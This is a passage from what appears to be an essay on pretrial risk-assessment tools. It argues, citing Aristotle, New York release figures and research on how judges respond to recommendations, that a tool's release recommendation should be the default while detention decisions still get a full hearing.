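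Aristotle himself says in the *Rhetoric* that good laws should settle as much as possible in advance and leave as little as possible to judges. He argues that a few wise lawmakers are easier to find than many wise judges, that lawmakers have more time to think, and that judges may be swayed by their feelings about the people in front of them. Angelova and colleagues' findings fit this argument well, which makes it harder to defend replacing a formula with judges' practical wisdom.

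People need practical wisdom to choose the rules for risk scores because a formula cannot make that choice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that deciding what a score should predict and how to measure its accuracy is already a value judgement. A tool that predicts any new arrest treats someone who will shoplift like someone who will commit an assault. Somebody also has to decide whether a 35 per cent chance of arrest is high enough to recommend jail. Officials can take months over these questions, hear from victims and former defendants, and publish their reasons. They can also check whether a proposed rule treats particular cases, like Owen's, acceptably.

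New York's tool recommended release without conditions for 88 per cent of people. If the city released all of them by default and gave everyone else a half-hour hearing, the hearings would take about 5,000 hours a year instead of 42,000. Some of these releases would be mistakes, since about 10 per cent of the people who received this recommendation and went free missed at least one court date. But the city would know how often people missed court and could change the rule. Prosecutors could still ask for a hearing if they had evidence that the tool did not include, such as a recent threat.

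A default might also help judges who release too few people because they fear blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for judges, who can point to the recommendation if someone they released commits a crime. Judges rarely face the same criticism for jailing a person who would not have committed one.

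The rule should not apply in reverse. If the county had jailed everyone with a score of 5 by default, no judge would have heard about the closed hostel. People whose scores point to detention have the most to lose from a mistake, so the court should spend the time it saves on their cases.
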